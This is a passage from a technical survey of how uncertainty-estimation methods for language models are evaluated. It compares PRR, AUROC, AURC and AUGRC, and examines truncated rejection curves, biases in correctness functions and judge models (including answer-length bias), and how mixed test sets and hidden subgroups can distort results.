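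Vazhentsev and colleagues prefer PRR to AUROC because it works with graded quality scores, can be restricted to realistic rejection rates, and is "less sensitive to class imbalance". The first two are real advantages, but the third can't be true of the replacement PRR, which contains the same information as AUROC when outputs are scored only as right or wrong.

They use the discard PRR, however, so that version needs a separate check. Suppose that whenever a threshold retains a fraction $x$ of the right outputs, it retains $x^3$ of the wrong ones. For example, a threshold that keeps half of the right outputs keeps an eighth of the wrong ones. AUROC is then 0.75, whatever share of the outputs is right. Keeping this relation fixed and changing only the share of right outputs gives:

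| Outputs that are right | AUROC | Replacement PRR | Discard PRR | Discard PRR, cut at 50% rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

AUROC doesn't depend on the class balance here, but both discard versions of PRR do. The truncated version is fairly stable once at least half the outputs are right, though no more stable than AUROC. If the concern is that AUROC looks too good when errors are rare, the full discard PRR is worse, since it is highest in the bottom row. Rare errors do make AUROC estimates noisy, but estimates of the replacement PRR have the same noise.

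### The weight of confident errors

The discard and replacement curves lead to different areas because they give different weights to errors at different ranks. An error at rank $t$, counting from the most certain output, is in the retained set whenever at least $t$ outputs remain. In AUGRC it contributes $1/N$ each time. In AURC it contributes $1/k$ when $k$ outputs remain, which is a lot when $k$ is small. Averaging over all retentions gives the following weights:

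$$w_{\text{AURC}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}, \qquad w_{\text{AUGRC}}(t) = \frac{N-t+1}{N^2}$$

With 20 outputs, they are:

| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most certain) | 0.180 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 20 (least certain) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Moving an error from rank 10 to rank 1 makes its contribution to AURC nearly five times as large but less than doubles its contribution to AUGRC. For an error at rank 1, the difference between the metrics grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 outputs, such an error has 9.8 times the average weight in AURC and twice the average in AUGRC.

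Traub and colleagues used three rankings of 20 predictions to show that AURC can therefore improve when both accuracy and AUROC get worse. The effect is easy to reproduce with other rankings of 20 outputs:

| | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong outputs | 1, 19, 20 | 12, 13, 15 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
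| AURC | 0.188 | 0.071 | 0.108 |
| AUGRC | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.085 |
| Replacement PRR | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Discard PRR | −0.28 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Rankings A and B have the same accuracy and the same AUROC, but A's AURC is more than twice B's because of the single error at rank 1. Ranking C has more errors than A and a lower AUROC, but its AURC is better. AUGRC is the same for A and B and worst for C.

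The choice of curve can change PRR substantially, as the last two rows show. Ranking A is a third of the way from random to perfect by the replacement PRR but clearly worse than random by the discard PRR. PRR corrects for the random and oracle areas but doesn't change how an area weights errors, so the discard version is as sensitive to confident errors as AURC.

This also happens with real classifiers. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs: an option to abstain that the network learns in training, and the entropy of predictions averaged over Monte Carlo dropout. The network with the learned option was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but the dropout entropy had the better AURC. Among all 13 scores they compared on this data set, the learned option ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the dropout entropy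 ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC. A few confident errors caused the reversal. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly penalising the network for problems with the labels.

When Traub and colleagues switched from AURC to AUGRC, the three top-ranked uncertainty scores changed on five of their six image data sets. The rankings were stable when they resampled each test set 500 times, so chance probably doesn't explain the change. They chose some training settings separately for each metric, but the rankings also differ when the settings are the same. The experiments include no generated text. Traub and colleagues expect graded error measures to make the problem worse, because a confident output can then have an unusually large error, but they didn't test this.

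They justify AUGRC with five requirements for a summary of the whole curve:

- It reflects both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the ranking.
- It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It judges a ranking by its distance from the ideal order, as AUROC does.
- It works with any confidence score.
- It works with any measure of error.

AURC fails the second and third requirements, as the example shows. AUROC fails the first two because it ignores accuracy, and the fifth because it needs right/wrong labels. The F1-retention curve of Malinin and colleagues scores each threshold by how well it separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs. It fails the second requirement because, with a perfect ranking, the area under it is 0.71 for a model with 56% accuracy but only 0.61 for a model that is always right. AUGRC meets all five requirements, according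 to Traub and colleagues' analysis.

AURC averages the error rate among retained outputs, weighting every retention level equally. This weighting has some justification, since one confident error sharply raises the error rate for a user who keeps only the top few outputs. But few users do that, and it is odd for a general benchmark to give them so much influence. The left end of the curve is also noisy because it is computed from very few outputs.

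### Whether accuracy belongs in the number

The first of the five requirements is controversial. Most users of PRR want to evaluate the uncertainty score separately from the model's accuracy, whereas Traub and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system. They define the goal as preventing undetected errors, which a system can do either by making fewer errors or by detecting the ones it makes.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, made the case for including accuracy with an artificial example. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and made worse copies of it on paper. Each copy has the same confidence scores as the original, but they changed the $m$ least confident of the correct predictions to wrong ones. The original is therefore at least as accurate as any copy at every threshold. Their results, in per cent, were:

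| Predictions changed to wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 0.605 |

AUROC improves as the classifier gets worse, because the added errors are the easiest to detect. By the identity above, the replacement PRR would rise from about 0.87 to 0.96. AURC correctly gets worse, and AUGRC would too, since each added error adds to its sum. Ding and colleagues warn that judging methods by AUROC rewards researchers for making a model less accurate.

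The example shows that AUROC can't be used to choose between models. The last copy's confidence scores do identify a larger share of its errors, as its AUROC indicates, but AUROC measures only the ranking, not the system's overall performance. Ding and colleagues also proved that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better curve throughout the risk-coverage plot exactly when it has the better curve throughout the ROC plot. So when accuracy is equal and the curves don't cross, both metrics favor the same model. Rankings A and B have equal accuracy and equal AUROC but very different AURCs, which is possible only because their curves cross.

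Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. Ding and colleagues object that it ignores differences in accuracy, while Traub and colleagues object that it still depends on them. Both objections have merit. In the example with the altered classifier, excess AURC falls from about 0.33% to 0.30%, which would suggest that the copy is slightly better even though it makes 300 more errors. But excess AURC also varies with accuracy when the ranking is equally useless. For right/wrong labels, a random score's excess AURC is $-\text{acc}\,\ln(\text{acc})$, which is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.347 at 50%. Dividing a score's excess AURC by this random-score value gives one minus the discard PRR.

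Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, reported both kinds of number, and their results show why it matters. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering. They also tested a version of one model that its developer had trained to reason. MathVista is a set of mathematical problems with pictures. The table compares two uncertainty scores on it, the probability of the answer's tokens and the share of ten sampled answers that agree:

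| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Answer probability: AUGRC | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.104 |
| Answer probability: PRR | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Agreement: AUGRC | 0.148 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| Agreement: PRR | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

(The accuracies are for single answers. Majority answers, which the agreement score uses, were right slightly more often.)

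For the answer probability, AUGRC improves from left to right while PRR falls almost to zero. Welch and colleagues attribute the better AUGRC to higher accuracy. The formula for a random score supports this, since it gives AUGRCs of 0.182, 0.148 and 0.099 at these accuracies. Prompting the model to reason would have lowered a random score's AUGRC by 0.034, twice as much as it lowered the answer probability's. In the last column, the answer probability has its best AUGRC but is slightly worse than random. Looking only at AUGRC would suggest that reasoning had made this uncertainty score more useful.

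Welch and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on an answer while reasoning, so that the text before the final answer makes it easy to predict, whether or not it is correct. They tested this on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge. In 3,900 cases where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, they masked every mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning, whereas masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Because the answers stayed the same, accuracy could not change, and PRR and AUGRC both improved, with AUGRC falling from 0.196 to 0.161.

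Welch and colleagues' PRR also differs from Malinin and Gales's. They describe a curve of the error rate as the system rejects more answers, which is a discard curve. On photographs of cats and dogs, where the model without reasoning was right 79.3% of the time, the answer probability had an AUGRC of 0.056. This implies a replacement PRR of about 0.58, but they report 0.71.

The dispute is easy to resolve for right/wrong labels, because readers can calculate AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC. If a paper reports only AUGRC, they cannot tell a better model from a better uncertainty score. No such formula exists when quality is graded, and the nearest equivalent is to report average quality along with PRR. A single combined number is still useful for choosing which system to deploy, especially when the choice of uncertainty score also changes the outputs.

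### Cutting the curve short

Many recent papers compute PRR over only part of the curve, most often up to 50% rejection. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that rejecting more than half of the outputs is usually impractical. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limit because in practice people reject only the most uncertain results.

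The cut also reduces the influence of confident errors. The most certain half of the outputs is retained at every point that counts, so an error at rank 1 has the same weight as one in the middle of the list. The cut removes noise from the left end of the curve as well. However, a PRR cut at 50% does not depend on the order within the most certain half. If a publisher plans to release only the best tenth of its translations, the truncated PRR does not measure how well the uncertainty score separates that tenth from the rest of the most certain half.

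Cutting off the curve at a maximum rejection rate can reverse a comparison. Rankings A and B, from the example with 20 outputs, have discard PRRs of −0.28 and 0.59 over the full range, but 0.54 and 0.17 with a cut at 50% rejection. Ranking A places two of its three errors at the end, where the system discards them first, and with the cut, its error at rank 1 does limited harm. Ranking B places its errors just past the middle, so most of them remain until the system has rejected over a quarter of the outputs. Ranking A is better for a system that rejects 10% of its outputs, and B is better for one that rejects half. The cut makes the comparison depend on the intended use, which is better than leaving it to the weights in AURC.

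Other limits give other values. The discard PRR of the ten translations depends on the cut as follows:

| Highest rejection rate included | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard PRR | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

At 10% it is perfect, since the only translation discarded is the worst one. Waldendorf and colleagues matched the limit to how common they expected hallucinations to be. They used 10% for parliamentary speeches, where about 1% to 6% of transcripts contained a hallucination, depending on the language and model, and 30% for phone calls, where 16% to 21% did. This makes sense for a system meant to catch hallucinations and little else, but their PRRs for speeches and phone calls aren't comparable with each other as a result.

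If the cut lies far beyond the error rate, PRR becomes lenient. CodeContests, a set of programming problems, is one of the agent benchmarks that Vazhentsev and colleagues use, and in some configurations only 12% of the runs fail. A perfect score would remove all the failures by rejecting 12% of the runs. A score that places every failure somewhere in the most uncertain 30% of runs, but orders the runs there at random, has a discard PRR of 0.76 with a cut at 50% and 0.32 with a cut at 12%. A user who can check only one run in eight would catch just 40% of the failures with this score, which the lower PRR reflects much better.

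The opposite problem arises when the error rate exceeds the rejection limit. If 80% of the outputs are wrong, even a perfect score leaves 60% wrong among those retained at 50% rejection. A PRR of 1 then means only that every rejected output was wrong, and the retained set may still be unusable. The same limit can therefore be lenient on one test set and uninformative about the usable outputs on another, so averaging results over many benchmarks, as both of Vazhentsev's studies do, mixes different kinds of test.

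Truncation can also give different PRRs to rankings with the same AUROC. Rankings A and B have the same AUROC and the same replacement PRR over the full range, but if the replacement curve stops at 50% rejection, their PRRs are 0.57 and 0.09. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some retentions are irrelevant. Readers can interpret this or any other truncated area only if they know the limit, the curve and the overall error rate.

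## When the quality measure is wrong

Every area and ratio computed from a performance-retention curve assumes that the quality scores are correct. The evaluator averages the scores that the correctness function produces, so errors in them change the height of the curve. These errors also distort the oracle curve, which sorts outputs by the same scores. The harm depends mostly on whether the errors are related to the uncertainty score.

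### Random errors

Suppose a correctness function flips each right/wrong label with probability $p$, whatever the answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out the effect on AUROC, which compares an answer labelled right with one labelled wrong. If the two labels are equally common, there are three cases:

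- Both labels are correct, with probability $(1-p)^2$. The score then orders the pair correctly with probability AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability $p^2$. The score then appears to order the pair correctly with probability 1 − AUROC.
- One label is wrong, with probability $2p(1-p)$. The two answers are then really of the same kind, and the score appears to succeed half the time.

Adding these up gives

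$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \text{AUROC}\cdot(1-2p) + p$$

With $p = 0.1$, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every score's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so in a large enough sample the scores keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink. Two scores with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.78 end up 0.016 apart instead of 0.02, and telling them apart takes about 1.6 times as many test cases.

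The loss is larger when one label is rare. A formula by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, covers this case and simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac12 + (a + b - 1)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right)$$

where $a$ is the share of answers labelled right that are right, and $b$ is the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong. If 80% of the answers are right and $p$ is 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.70. If 95% are right, it becomes 0.59, because about two thirds of the answers labelled wrong are then right answers with a flipped label. The same correctness function therefore does more damage as models improve.

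Both studies measure AUROC, and Ielanskyi and colleagues leave the effect on the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) to future work. For random errors, the effect can be derived. If each right/wrong label is flipped with probability $p$, a true accuracy of $a$ is measured as $p + (1-2p)a$ at every retention level. With $p = 0.1$, if the true accuracy rises from 80% to 95% as the evaluator discards half the answers, the measured accuracy rises from 74% to 86%. For right/wrong labels, the replacement PRR equals 2·AUROC − 1, so at the same $p$, a PRR of 0.60 falls to 0.48 with balanced labels and to 0.40 when 80% of the answers are right.

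If the errors in graded quality scores average out to zero and are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the expected curve doesn't change, because each point is an average. The oracle curve rises, because sorting by noisy quality scores favours outputs that the metric overrated. This makes the oracle look better than any real score could be, so the PRR shrinks, again by the same factor for every uncertainty score evaluated on the same outputs. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with equal spread, the factor is $1/\sqrt2$, and a PRR of 0.60 becomes 0.42.

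This gives a rough check on Malinin and Gales's theory that BLEU's faults explain their low PRRs for translation. If BLEU's errors were as large as the real variation in quality, a PRR of 66% would fall to 47%, which is about the drop they found from clear speech to English–German translation for the length-normalised probability. But random errors should lower every uncertainty score's PRR by the same proportion. The PRR of the chain-rule entropy fell much further, from 61% to 28%, so random error in BLEU can't be the whole explanation.

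### Errors related to the uncertainty score

The ranking of uncertainty scores becomes unreliable if the correctness function and an uncertainty score respond to the same irrelevant property of the output. Suppose a model gives 400 answers, 200 short and 200 long, and 70% of each group are right. Answer length is then useless as an uncertainty score. A second score, unrelated to length, is informative, and 90% of the answers in the half it rates most certain are right.

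Now let a correctness function reject half of the right long answers and make no other mistakes. It accepts 140 short answers and 70 long ones, so the measured accuracy is 52.5%. Discarding the long answers raises it to 70%. The informative score keeps 90 right short answers and 90 right long ones, but the correctness function accepts only 45 of the latter, so the measured accuracy of its 200 answers is 67.5%. The useless score wins:

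| | All retained | Shorter half retained | Informative score, half retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Measured, a quarter of right answers rejected at random | 52.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Measured, half of right long answers rejected | 52.5% | 70% | 67.5% |

Both faulty correctness functions make 70 mistakes, and a larger test set won't help with the second. Its mistakes also lower the measured performance of any score that tends to assign higher confidence to long answers.

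For graded quality, write the measured quality of each output as its true quality plus an error. Averages add, so the measured curve is the true curve plus the average error among the retained outputs:

$$Q_{\text{measured}}(r) = Q_{\text{true}}(r) + \bar{b}(r)$$

If a metric scores every output five points too low, the whole curve drops by five points and the PRR doesn't change. But if a metric takes off one point per extra word, and discarding half the outputs shortens the average retained output by six words, the curve rises six points without any improvement in quality. This part of Santilli and colleagues' argument therefore applies to graded retention curves as much as to AUROC.

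### Answer length

Something similar happens with real metrics. Sequence probability makes longer answers look more uncertain, and ROUGE-L tends to score them lower. The usual form of ROUGE-L combines recall, the share of the reference that the answer contains, with precision, the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is the single word "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has perfect recall but a precision of 1/6, so it scores 0.29.

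At the common threshold of 0.5, the full sentence counts as wrong. Using the graded score doesn't solve the problem. If half the answers are short and half are full sentences, the average ROUGE-L is 0.64, and discarding the full sentences raises it to 1, although every answer was right. Huang and colleagues found instability when they varied the ROUGE-L threshold, and this also affects the area under an accuracy-rejection curve. A graded curve avoids that instability but keeps the length bias.

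Santilli and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing 8 uncertainty methods under 7 correctness functions, using 4 language models and 4 question-answering data sets. The models had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", while references for such questions are often a word or two. Human raters also checked 450 answers from one model, with four raters per answer.

When the correctness function compared words or text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), using an answer's length in tokens or characters as the uncertainty score was competitive with real uncertainty methods. When the correctness function was a judge model or AlignScore, length ranked last. These two functions also agreed best with the human raters and gave a more stable ranking of the methods. ROUGE-L recall was next best. It ignores the length of the answer, but a model can get an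 undeservedly high score by listing several possible answers.

Santilli and colleagues suspect that length bias also explains why sequence probability ranked high in LM-Polygraph, an earlier benchmark. They didn't recompute its results, but the benchmark used PRR, so their suspicion applies directly to retention curves.

Length is the easiest shared bias to find, but there may be others. For example, unusual words might raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference. A more obvious risk is that uncertainty scores trained on labelled answers can learn the mistakes in those labels. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses a Qwen model to label the training answers and a Llama model to label the test answers. This guards against learning mistakes specific to one labelling model, but not mistakes that both make.

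### Correcting scores for length

A different approach is to remove length from the uncertainty score. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty $u$ of an output from its length $|y|$, and keep only what the line doesn't explain:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha |y| + \beta)$$

They tested this with PRR and graded quality scores, mostly on translation into English. For Llama 3.1 8B on German–English, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose steeply with length. Perplexity and average token entropy, which are supposed to be free of length effects, fell slightly with length, so dividing by length had overcorrected. The three learned quality metrics, including COMET, depended much less on length, though COMET fell noticeably with length on one German–English test set.

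The correction raised the PRR of sequence probability by an average of 0.09 under COMET and that of perplexity by 0.05. It did nothing for a score based on the similarity of sampled translations, which depended little on length in the first place. The best available score for Llama on Russian–English improved from 0.45 to 0.59 on one test set and from 0.43 to 0.53 on another. (Their main table gives identical PRRs for the other two metrics throughout, apparently by mistake, so the COMET results are safer to use.)

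Removing the effect of length from an uncertainty score altogether would be wrong if longer outputs really are worse. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems where a solution is marked correct if its final number is correct, accuracy clearly fell as solutions got longer. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and adjust the uncertainty score to follow it. On GSM8K, this raised the PRR of perplexity by 0.09 but did not change the PRR of sequence probability, presumably because sequence probability already penalises length.

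This second step depends on an accurate quality metric. On news summaries, AlignScore rose slightly with length. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that longer summaries capture more of the essential content, but they didn't check this against human ratings. If AlignScore favours long summaries regardless of quality, the adjustment adds that bias to the uncertainty score, and the PRR rises because the score and the metric share it. Fitting the second line to human ratings would avoid this.

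Length alone may therefore score well even when the quality metric is sound. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested answer length as a method, and it ranked in the top three in 31% of their question-answering tests even when they averaged over several judge models. They suggest that a model may write more when it doesn't know the answer. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which limited how much the model could do this. A length-only curve is a useful control, as in the translation experiments of Xiao and colleagues, but checking whether its rise is real requires accurate quality scores.

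### Choosing a favourable correctness function

Ielanskyi and colleagues also compared correctness functions on two question-answering data sets and found that word-matching metrics and judge models produced different rankings of the uncertainty methods. One cause was that the widely used implementations of BLEU return zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than four words, and those of ROUGE-2 return zero if either has fewer than two. Most references had one or two words, so many right answers scored zero.

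This gives researchers room to make a method look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable correctness function and settings for each method, and counted how often it then ranked in the top three:

| Uncertainty method | Average over judges | Most favourable correctness function |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
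| Sequence probability | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |

The least-likely-token score rose from outside the leading methods to the top three in half the tests, although neither the method nor the answers changed. A researcher could produce such a result without intending to mislead, by trying several metrics and keeping the one that seems to work. Graded curves leave fewer settings to choose, but researchers must still choose between BLEU, ROUGE and COMET.

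Their first remedy is to use several judge models and prompts, compute the AUROC separately for each, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40. Disagreement between judges also exposed faulty test questions. For example, one question asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its reference answer was misprinted as "(Wild) at" instead of "(Wild) cat".

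Averaging AUROCs across judges reduces the scatter but not the shrinkage towards 0.5. If three judges each mislabel 10% of the answers at random, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 under each, and the average is still 0.74. If the judges err independently, taking a majority vote first reduces the error rate to 2.8% and gives an AUROC of 0.78. For discard curves, averaging the judges' curves gives the same result as averaging their quality scores and drawing one curve. The order does matter for PRR, because the oracle curve is less exaggerated when it is drawn from averaged quality scores. Neither method removes a bias that all the judges share.

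Tasks with exact checks remove errors in the quality measure. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. On COLLIE, most judges failed to reproduce the ranking of uncertainty methods given by the exact checks. The judges compared each text with a reference, although two completely different texts can both meet the constraints. Only the largest judges with an adapted prompt came closer. The drawback of exact checks is that the best uncertainty method varied between kinds of task, so the best method for code may not be the best for open questions.

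The third remedy combines results using Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each combination of model and data set is treated as a game between two uncertainty methods, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. Every method starts at 1,000 points, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning. The ratings can combine studies that tested only partly overlapping sets of methods. They also make it harder to present a few favourable results as typical. But a biased correctness function still produces the wrong winners, and a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2. PRRs could replace the AUROCs without any other change.

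### Tests against human labels

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used an automatic correctness function, only 14 checked it against human judgements. They then ran their own check with four language models and seven uncertainty scores. A person labelled 100 answers per model from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of whose questions here were ambiguous. Ilia and Aziz used these labels as the truth and graded the automatic judges, which ranged from exact matching to language models, as good, medium or poor by their agreement with them. The table gives the average change in AUROC for the best and worst score in three of the settings:

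| Setting | Uncertainty score | AUROC, human labels | Good judges | Medium judges | Poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | Best: stated confidence | 0.92 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| | Worst: agreement of samples | 0.69 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Llama 8B, ambiguous questions | Best: probability of "true" | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| | Worst: entropy | 0.52 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
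| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | Best: agreement of samples | 0.82 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| | Worst: entropy | 0.67 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.29 |

Ilia and Aziz conclude that judge errors harm the most informative scores most. Even random errors would cause part of this effect, because they reduce a score's measured value more the further it is above 0.5. With $p = 0.1$ and balanced labels, 0.92 would fall by 0.08 and 0.69 by 0.04. Choosing the best of seven scores on 100 answers also favours scores that did well on those labels by chance, and some of that advantage disappears under any other labels.

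But random errors can't lower a score from 0.79 to 0.42 or raise one from 0.67 to 0.96. Those changes must come from related errors, or from judges that put nearly all the answers in one class, leaving few in the other for comparison.

A judge's overall agreement with people only roughly predicted whether it ranked the uncertainty scores correctly. Among judges that agreed well with the human labels, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others. This happened for the same reason as in the 400-answer example, where two correctness functions made the same number of mistakes but only one changed the winner.

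Ilia and Aziz also looked at two points on the risk-coverage curve for TriviaQA: the error rate when 80% of answers are retained, and the share of answers that can be retained at a 20% error rate. Errors in the quality measure again worsened the results more for the better uncertainty scores. This is the most direct evidence that the AUROC findings also hold for retention curves, although it uses right/wrong labels. The PRR experiments of Vashurin and colleagues use graded quality but include no human ratings for comparison. Neither study shows how much a whole curve based on COMET or ROUGE differs from one based on graded human ratings.

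### Limits of judge models

Judge models are the best automatic option in most of these comparisons, but they have biases too. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as the judge and in the uncertainty method. A model that has learned something false may give a wrong answer with high confidence and then, as the judge, mark that answer as correct, which makes its confidence look justified.

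There is a hint of this in Ilia and Aziz's data. They used Llama 8B both to answer questions and as one of the judges. When it judged its own TriviaQA answers, the wrong answers it accepted tended to have a high length-normalised probability. This evidence is a single plot from 100 answers, and they don't discuss it as a case of self-judging. Giving the judge a reference answer and asking only whether the model's answer matches it should reduce the problem, because the judgement then depends less on what the judge learned in training.

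Judges also tend to overrate answers from their own model family, according to earlier work reviewed in *CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to combine several judges while accounting for shared biases. All the outputs on one retention curve usually come from the same model, so a uniform bonus raises the whole curve without favouring any uncertainty score. The bias matters mainly when a study compares curves from different models.

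The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. The largest audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgements and found a bias towards longer answers of less than 0.011. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates a clear bias, with a coefficient of 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268). The two numbers come from different kinds of analysis and aren't on the same scale. Both studies concern judges that choose the better of two answers, whereas most uncertainty studies ask whether one answer matches a reference. Santilli and colleagues examined that task and found that length had little effect on their judge.

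Norman and colleagues also show that a validation can easily mislead. The judges' raw agreement with the benchmark's labels was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 80% of the time, but its kappa is zero. Repeating the judgements doesn't reliably expose bias either, since two of the judges gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs but still strongly preferred answers in a particular position.

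An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can try to correct for them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying one correction to both models in a comparison can reverse the result, with high apparent confidence. The same can happen when comparing two uncertainty scores. In the example with 400 answers, the faulty correctness function accepts 75% of the right answers overall and none of the wrong ones, so dividing the measured accuracy by 0.75 seems sensible. This gives the right accuracy for the full set (70%) and for the half chosen by the informative score (90%). For the shorter half, chosen by the useless score, it gives 93% when the true accuracy is 70%, so the useless score still ranks above the informative one.

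The correction fails because the correctness function makes no mistakes on short answers, and the retained half contains only short answers. The evaluator would need to estimate error rates separately for the outputs that each score retains, by having people label a sample of those outputs at each retention level of interest, as well as a sample of the whole test set. Ilia and Aziz found that 100 human labels per setting were enough to tell good judges from poor ones, though finer distinctions would need more.

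## When the test set or the sample size misleads

A curve can mislead even when every quality score is correct, because its shape depends on which outputs the evaluator put in the test set, and its left-hand end depends on very few of them.

### Mixed test sets

Suppose a test set combines two equal pools of translations, with an average quality of 33 in pool A and 3 in pool B. An uncertainty score rates everything in pool B as less certain than everything in pool A, but its order within each pool is random. Pool B therefore goes first:

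| Retention | Share of A retained | Share of B retained | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 18 |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 19.7 |
| 75% | 100% | 50% | 23 |
| 60% | 100% | 20% | 28 |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 33 |
| 25% | 50% | 0% | 33 |

Average quality nearly doubles, although the score doesn't separate good translations from bad ones within either pool. The only visible hint of this is that the curve is flat below 50% retention. The summary numbers are also misleading. If 33 and 3 were the pools' percentages of correct answers, the score would have an AUROC of 0.75 and a replacement PRR of 0.51 on the mixture, but an AUROC of 0.5 and a PRR of 0 within each pool.

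The result also depends on the proportions. If pool B made up 5% of the test set instead of half, average quality would rise only from 31.5 to 33, and the PRR would be 0.07.

The mixed German–Dutch test has this structure. Xiao and colleagues' translation model had a BLEU of 33 on German, and its nonsense translations of Dutch could plausibly have scored 3. BLEUVar's wide lead on the mixture could have come entirely from telling the two languages apart.

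The check is to draw one curve per pool. Xiao and colleagues did so, and BLEUVar passes. On German alone, BLEU was 39.39 at 40% retention, compared with about 32 for random rejection. If BLEUVar put all the Dutch last, 20% of the mixture would be the same sentences as 40% of the German, so the mixed curve would also be at about 39 there. A score that only separated the languages would reach 33. Starting from 18 for the whole mixture, about 15 of the 21 points would come from separating the languages and 6 from ranking the German translations. (This is a rough calculation, because BLEU over a whole test set isn't an average of sentence scores.)

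A mixed test set is reasonable if users will submit Dutch in roughly the tested proportion. Mixing can also make a useful score look bad. For example, the copy-through effect could make the curve for Malinin and Gales's total uncertainty fall on a mixture of English and French.

### Groups within the average

Most test sets contain groups that nobody has marked as separate pools. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) drew separate curves for groups in five image and text data sets, chosen because a model can learn a misleading shortcut from them. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube on the X-ray. The model then fails on untreated patients, who have no tube and need the diagnosis most.

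Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as retention fell, but the least accurate group often gained little or nothing. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the least accurate group improved from 65% to 75% when half the examples were retained, while the next-worst group improved from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, a test of identifying hair colour in photographs, the least accurate group's accuracy fell. On the other three data sets, that group's accuracy rose at some retentions and fell at others.

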